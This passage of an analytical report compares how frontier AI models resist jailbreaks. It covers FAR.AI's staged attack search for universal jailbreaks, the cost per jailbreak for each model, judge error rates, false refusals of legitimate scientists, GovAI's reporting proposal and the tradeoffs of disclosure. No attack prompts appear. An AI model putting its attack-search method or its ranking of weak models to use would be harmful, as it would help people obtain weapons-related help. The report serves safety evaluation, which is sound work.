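The policy more than halved the rate for the three older models but hardly changed it for Astra. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with such actions, so it probably already did most of what the policy requires. Nobody was attacking the agents, so these are not attack success rates.

### The newest releases

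OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's statement that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both models, Astra and Sol, for high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks had declined. The decline shows that a newer model is not always harder to attack. The adjustment may have raised the false refusal rate.

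Anthropic's main claim about Claude Fable 5.2 is that its safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1's, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Without the two underlying rates and an attack success rate for each model, a reader can't tell how many users this affects or whether Anthropic simply raised the threshold for blocking requests.

Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Gemini 4 Argon, in the same month. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* quotes a Google executive as saying that the company is strengthening its safeguards alongside the models' capabilities, but the statement includes no rate to compare with others'. FAR.AI's test gives comparable figures for an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

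### FAR.AI's test of four models

Timm and colleagues avoided many of these problems by running the same attacks on models from four developers, with the developers' safeguards in place. They used 360 goals, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. Half are requests for technical details with little legitimate use, and the other half include an openly stated harmful purpose.

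The testers assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of known techniques, and an experienced tester put together another 500. Running every attack on every goal would have been too expensive, so they dropped weak attacks early. They did this separately for each model and area:

| Stage | Goals in the area | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

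An attack that passes the last stage in at least one area counts as a universal jailbreak. The early stages should screen out few such attacks. If an attack truly works on 75% of goals and the judge makes no mistakes, it has a 97% chance of at least four successes in eight.

The testers measured the baseline with unusual care, sending each request ten times without an attack and counting it as a success if any response gave harmful help. Grok 4.5 gave harmful help with 15 of the 360 goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. The attacks themselves therefore account for most of the success against Grok and Gemini.

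The testers also recorded how often each developer's software rejected a plain request before the model generated anything. Gemini's software rejected nearly all the biological requests but almost none of the others. Grok's rejected over 80% of the biological requests, about 39% of the chemical ones and few of the rest. Biology was the only area in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that screening protected both models there. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the chemical weapons area with hardly any such rejections, so defences other than screening before generation can also work.

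Fable 5's software rejected all the plain requests. The leaderboard doesn't test harmless requests, so it can't show how many legitimate chemists and biologists the same filter turns away.

### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues calculated their headline figures by dividing what they spent on testing a model with random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They found 63 for Grok 4.5 at about $58 each, which implies total spending of about $3,700, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at about $278 each, which implies about $5,000.

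A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, and the 63 may include many slight variations on one idea. The testers therefore made another estimate for an attacker who tries attacks in random order. This attacker tests each attack on eight requests, continues to 103 if at least half succeed, and stops at the first attack that proves universal. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

$$\text{cost} = c \times (8 + 95s) \times \frac{1}{u} \times r$$

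Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of attacks that pass the eight-request screen, *u* is the share that pass both tests, and *r* is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose an attempt costs $0.02, 10% of attacks pass the screen and 1% pass both tests. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs $0.35. The attacker has to try about 100 attacks to find one that passes both tests, which costs $35, or $70 if near-duplicates double the number of attacks needed.

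| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of one, median area | $164 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| The same without the screen | $925 | $3,300 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

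Every measure ranks the models in the same order, but the ranking of the areas depends on the measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls cyberattacks Grok's weakest area, at $24 per jailbreak found. But the estimated cost of a single jailbreak is $206 for cyberattacks, higher than for any other area in which the testers found one.

The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every area. The technical report contradicts this. It records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one area.

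For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, *u* would be zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. The testers instead use the rule of three, which puts *u* at no more than 3/*N* after *N* failed attacks, so an attacker would need at least *N*/3 attacks on average. That gives the bound of about $14,200.

The bound depends on how many attacks the testers ran, so a tenth as many against the same models would have made it about a tenth as high. It is the same for both models in all five areas, so it can't be used to tell which is stronger.

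Timm and colleagues write that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a universal jailbreak exists. That claim is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost. Even if the true average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would, by chance, spend less than $1,500. The bound also applies only to random search with FAR.AI's tools. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. A skilled attacker might find a way past the stronger models for less, although the expert did not in 500 attacks.

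The often-repeated "hundredfold" gap between the models comes from comparing the $58 average with a bound from the other method. With that method alone, the gap between Grok's median and the bound is still large, at about 87-fold.

### Weaknesses of the leaderboard

The judge combines three ratings by GPT-5.4-mini: whether the response complies, whether it addresses the goal, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. People checked 600 responses. After a review of disagreements, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the successful attacks.

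The second figure is hard to apply elsewhere because the testers balanced most of the sample between responses the judge had counted as successes and responses it had counted as failures. According to their tables, the judge had counted 206 of the sampled responses from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as failures, but 58 of these (28%) were real successes. If that share held in a run where the judge counted only 20% of responses as successes, the judge would miss more than half of the real successes. The testers also re-examined only the cases where people and the judge disagreed, so mistakes that both had made stayed in the data.

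The counts of 63 and 18 universal jailbreaks are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed some, but argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. Their evidence covers only Grok and Gemini, on which the judge had similar miss rates. The sample included 200 random responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of the two strongest models. None was a real success, which is reassuring about those models but leaves the judge's miss rate on them unknown, because there were no successes to miss.

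The testers did not check whether the answers were correct or would help an attacker. Outside experts disagreed about some of the chemical and explosives goals, which may have legitimate uses. The test covers chat, but not agents or adaptive attackers.

These omissions matter less for the Minimal Standard that FAR.AI published with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably produces harmful help in the five areas. FAR.AI chose techniques that other companies' deployed defences already stop. A model that fails is therefore clearly behind its competitors, but better attacks may still work against one that passes. As developers fix the listed weaknesses, passing will become weaker evidence of security, so FAR.AI plans to revise the list.

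FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted version before publication so they could correct factual errors. Neither its technical report nor its announcement includes a reply from any of them.

### GovAI's proposal for biological misuse

An outside tester can compare only what it can reach through a public service. Developers know much more about their own safeguards, and GovAI, a research organisation, proposes a common way for them to report it. Its 2026 report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations:

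| Recommendation | Comparison problem it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, with false positive rates on harmless prompts | Different test prompts, different mixes of categories, and low rates that come from refusing too much |
| Standardise reports of how easily attackers can bypass safeguards and how the model performs when they do | Different attacker effort, and "successes" that give useless answers |
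| Report separately for each major deployment configuration | Rates that apply to only one set of safeguards |
| State how requirements tighten as the model becomes more able to help with misuse | None directly, but it would set how low a rate must be |
| Report how new findings change the assessment | Rates that are out of date |
| Create trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers | False refusals of legitimate scientists |
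| Add other oversight where those programmes relax restrictions | Assuming that the public version's protection also covers researchers' access |

The recommendation on configurations addresses the already common practice of releasing one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released with two levels of safeguards. A low attack success rate for Fable 5.1 on biological requests would be weak evidence of a low rate for Mythos 5.1, even though the underlying model is the same.

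Shared benchmarks would solve the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's two Gray Swan rates only if developers used the same settings, number of attempts and judge. The benchmarks would also need a private portion and be difficult enough to rank models. FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, so that test can't rank them in the one area GovAI's proposal covers.

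*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* acknowledges that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how to combine all three into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A single level would be easier for a regulator to use than a dozen rates, but two deployments could reach the same level with very different weaknesses, so developers should publish the separate results too. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

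### How much to disclose

The argument against publishing everything about a test is that attackers can read it too. A list of the most effective techniques could help them almost as much as a working jailbreak. FAR.AI's expert found universal jailbreaks for Grok at about 12 times the rate of random search, mainly by knowing which techniques to combine, so publishing that knowledge would save attackers most of the search.

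Even a ranking could help attackers. FAR.AI warns that someone refused by one model will probably try others, and its leaderboard shows which ones to try. The argument for publishing it anyway is that a determined attacker could find this out for a few hundred dollars, while customers and governments would otherwise have no independent comparison. That argument is convincing for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It would be weaker if a tester had spent months finding one hidden flaw in a strong system, because publishing the result might tell attackers something they couldn't easily learn themselves.

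FAR.AI's public report gives the method, attack success rates, costs and the judge's errors, but redacts details of the successful attacks. The affected developers received unredacted transcripts. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can apply for the full report.

The public report includes only a few of the 360 goals, so most readers can't judge the chemical and explosives goals that experts disagreed about. FAR.AI also decides who counts as an established researcher. An independent group with full access could partly make up for the public's lack of access by checking a random sample of goals and verdicts and publishing only the error rates.

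Developers can publish most of the entries missing from the table of published rates and still keep their attack prompts secret. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many attempts a rate covers, which judge counted the successes, whether the safeguards were on, or how many harmless requests the system refused.
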